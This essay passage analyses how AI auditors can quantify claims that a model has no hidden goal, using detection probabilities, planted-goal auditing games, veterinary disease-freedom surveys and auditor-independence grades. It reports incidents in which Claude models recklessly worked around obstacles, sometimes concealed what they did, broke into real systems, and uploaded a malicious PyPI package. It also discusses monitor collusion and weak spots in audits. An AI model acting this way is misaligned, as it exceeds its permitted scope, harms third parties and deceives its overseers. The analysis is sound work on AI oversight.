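More direct evidence comes from problems that an audit missed in a real model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. Early versions then took reckless steps to get round obstacles in their work and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic admits that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It saw the most concerning behaviour during complex internal work, not in its evaluation suite.

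The other miss had worse consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

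The auditing missed a propensity, not a hidden goal. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises. It found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and it had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards. Mythos Preview was not among the four models, so the incidents don't refute the April claim that it has no dangerous hidden goals.

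The detection probability d can be close to zero even for a problem that is easy to produce. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Running that test once would probably have exposed the problem, and would have helped much more than repeating the existing tests.

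Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30% of runs. At that rate, four independent runs would all look harmless about a quarter of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these simulated results apply to the real world.

The search for incidents also involved an absence claim. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. A fourth incident was found there in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents supports a detection probability of at least 0.47 for incidents like them, which makes the second absence claim stronger than the first. The evidence would be better if the search's designers had not already known what those four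 incidents looked like.

### How the wording has changed

Anthropic's wording has become more careful over the past year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". In the April system card, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but warns that the company's methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

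Anthropic published another risk report in August. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its central claim as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic is less confident in a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

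The August wording is better than the February heading because it presents absence as a judgement about something unknown and separates problems that an audit should catch from problems it might not. But none of these phrases contains a number, so one reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 0.04% and another 4%. Neither could tell how much the conclusion would change if auditors had overestimated their chance of finding a problem.

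thezvi asks Anthropic, "are you sure you would notice?" The models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 runs, and nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The blogger also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. And Anthropic itself accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. Those claims are therefore not independent reasons for confidence. Even so, thezvi agrees that Anthropic would probably know about pervasive misalignment.

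Outside review can expose a weak argument. METR reviewed a different part of the February report, which covered the risk from AI that automates research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Someone reviewing a claim that a model has no hidden goal would want to challenge the value of d, which is difficult if the auditors have not given one.

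### Declaring a disease or a pest absent

Veterinary authorities declare herds and regions free of a disease without testing every animal. They first choose a design prevalence, the smallest share of infected animals that a survey must be able to detect. Suppose it is 1%, and the test detects 90% of infected animals. If the disease is present at that level, each randomly chosen animal has a 0.9% chance of testing positive, and 332 animals will all test negative about 5% of the time. If the test detects only 60% of infected animals, the chance of missing the disease is 14%. If the test does detect 90% but only one animal in a thousand is infected, the chance is 74%. The survey can therefore support a claim that the disease is not present at 1% or more, but it provides little evidence about lower levels.

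Claims about hidden goals need a similar limit. It could be based on a rough measure Anthropic suggests, the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation in the model. Auditors could state the smallest share for which they think their detection probability d holds. The share can be tiny for real behaviour. According to Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview was dishonest about its reckless workarounds, or made them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would have at most a 0.4% chance of including such a case. Auditors can do much better by choosing provocative situations instead of sampling at random, but only for behaviour they think to provoke.

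A finding of freedom from disease also goes out of date, because an infected animal may arrive after the survey. Further training can do the same to an audit of a model. If the auditors in the running example really had reached 0.04%, and further training then had a 1% chance of creating a hidden goal, the probability would rise to 1.04%. Anthropic warns that its findings may not extend even to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. A statement of confidence should therefore name the exact version of the model audited.

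Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009) ask how wrong an estimate of an invasive species' detectability can be before declaring the species eradicated no longer meets the manager's requirements. In the running example, the claim "under 1%" still holds after four clean sweeps if the detection probability was overestimated by almost 0.25, and after eight if it was overestimated by 0.47. This greater tolerance for error is a better reason to run more sweeps than the lower reported probability, although the sweeps have to be independent.

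### Who did the searching

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that every audit of an AI agent should carry grades for its independence. They score three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it runs on the same model as the system it audits and relies on that system's own account of what it did.

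Shared components matter because auditors with the same blind spot miss the same faults. If γ is the chance of a miss that all the auditors share, and q is the chance that one auditor misses for its own reasons when there is no shared miss, then k auditors all miss with probability

γ + (1 − γ)q^k.

Adding auditors reduces the second term but can't reduce γ. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate γ from other research, which found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. They calculate that shared causes could account for up to 46% of each judge's misses.

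If the same were true of the running example, γ would be 46% of the 0.2 chance of a miss, or 0.092. Four clean sweeps would then leave a 2.3% chance of a hidden goal instead of 0.04%, and further sweeps would hardly reduce it. The 2.3% is pessimistic. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that 46% is the largest share consistent with the data, that the true share could be zero, and that the judges were rating text, not auditing models.

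Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how much an internal team would add by using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's own logs. In two of the four classes of fault, the team would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, and in the other two it would find none. The 5.9% depends on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, and it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible choices. The estimate shows why it matters who does the audit, but nobody should rely on the figure itself.

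Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to grade and monitor Mythos Preview. To check for collusion, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and found few important problems that the models had missed. An auditor that is a different version of the same model and shares its tools scores 1 for components on the independence scale. A person who repeats a check shares none of those components, although people and models may still find the same cases difficult.

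The last step of the protocol is the most useful for absence claims. Where someone has measured an auditor's performance, Ghanem and Al-Bander want the report to give its detection floor, effectively a lower limit on d, and its false-flag rate, which corresponds to f. They want both or neither, because an auditor that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate.

The weakness is that an auditor whose performance nobody has measured can leave both out. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a stricter rule for other gaps. If a developer won't disclose which components it uses, the audit can score no more than 1 for components, and if a record doesn't state what it covers, nobody may draw conclusions from it about anything else. The same rule would suit the detection probability, d. If nobody has measured d, the report should treat zero as a possible value, which would leave the probability of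 a hidden goal at the prior.

### A model statement

The auditors in the running example could put all of this into a few sentences. Suppose that their method has found three planted goals in three tries:

> Before the audit, we put the probability that this version of the model has a hidden goal at 20%. Four sweeps found none. The same method found all three goals our colleagues planted in other models, which supports a detection probability of at least 0.37 with 95% confidence. We assume that a real goal would be at least as easy to find as those three, the sweeps are independent, and there are no false alarms. On those assumptions, the probability of a hidden goal is now at most 3.8%. It is under 1% only if the detection probability is at least 0.55, which our tests do not establish.

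The table sets out the entries in this statement and what Anthropic's April update offers for each.

| Entry | Running example | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | A "moderately strong" belief that there are no coherent misaligned goals |
| Sweeps | Four, all clean | One assessment that combines several methods |
| Planted goals found | 3 of 3 | Mostly found in four games, missed in the latest |
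| Range for d | 0.37 to 1 | None |
| Resulting probability | 0 to 3.8% | "Moderate confidence" in absence |
| Break-even d for "under 1%" | 0.55 | None |
| Transfer to real goals | At least as easy to find as the planted ones | Rare behaviours may escape |

Anthropic had much of the material for such a statement: a record of games, an account of which behaviours the audit might miss, and an argument about concealment. It did not say what range of d it inferred from them or how low d could be before its conclusion failed.

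An audit must count every planted goal it tested, including any it missed. If the auditors had tested their method on four planted goals and missed one, leaving out the miss would lower the reported limit from 7.4% to 3.8%. Testing more planted goals can also strengthen the claim considerably. Finding five out of five would lower the limit to 1.02%, and finding six out of six would be enough to report "under 1%".

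The assumption about transfer affects the result more. If a method is only half as likely to find a real goal as a planted one, the lower end of the range for d is 0.18 and the probability of a hidden goal could be as high as 10%. If success on planted goals is no evidence of success on real ones, that probability could be 20%. More tests on planted goals of the same kind can't show how well success transfers, so the auditors have to argue for their assumption. They might point out that they planted the goals through broad training and that the goals appear only in rare situations.

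The statement also assumes that there are no false alarms, which the auditors would have to test on innocent models. In the saboteur game, the investigator flagged neither of two innocent models, but that only puts the 95% upper limit on f at 0.78, which is too high to show that finding nothing is any evidence against a hidden goal. If auditors tested 29 innocent models and flagged none, the limit would be 10%. Combined with a d of at least 0.37, that would raise the highest probability of a hidden goal from 3.8% to 5.7%.

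A developer may have reason to keep some of the detail private. Anthropic withheld its description of the main weaknesses in its monitoring so that future models would not learn about them from their training data. A list of the goals that an audit seldom finds could be just as useful to a model trying to hide one or a person trying to plant one. The developer could publish the overall figures and show the detection rates for particular goals only to outside reviewers.

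### One number or a range?

A single probability is useful because a developer can compare it with a limit or with the figure for an earlier model. Researchers can also score an auditor's probabilities for accuracy, which is much harder to do with phrases like "very unlikely". They can ask for the probabilities in an auditing game before revealing which models have hidden goals. The investigator in the saboteur game gave such figures.

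The auditors can also give a single figure without assuming a value for d. If they treat every value of d as equally likely before the three finds in three tries, averaging over d afterwards gives 0.36%.

The 3.8% at the top of the range also depends on an arbitrary choice of confidence level for the lower bound on d. Using 90% instead of 95% would lower the highest probability of a hidden goal to 2.0%, and using 99% would raise it to 8.7%. Readers may also ignore the middle of a range and quote whichever end suits them.

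A developer who sees only "0.36%" can't tell whether it comes from a few tests or hundreds. The auditors ran only three, but they would also get about 0.36% if hundreds of tests had shown that d was 0.65. In that case, testing with more planted goals would hardly change the figure, and they would need more independent sweeps or a better method to lower it. With only three tests, the figure depends heavily on their prior over d, and a few more planted goals could change it a lot.

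When auditors claim that a model has no hidden goal, they should therefore first report the highest probability of a hidden goal that their evidence allows, along with the break-even d. They can add the averaged figure if they state which distribution it assumes. If a developer requires a probability under 5%, the range from 0 to 3.8% is enough, as long as the developer accepts the assumption about transfer. If the requirement is under 1%, the averaged figure meets it but the top of the range does not. Before releasing the model, the developer could ask the auditors to look for three more planted goals. If they found all three, the whole range would be below 1%.
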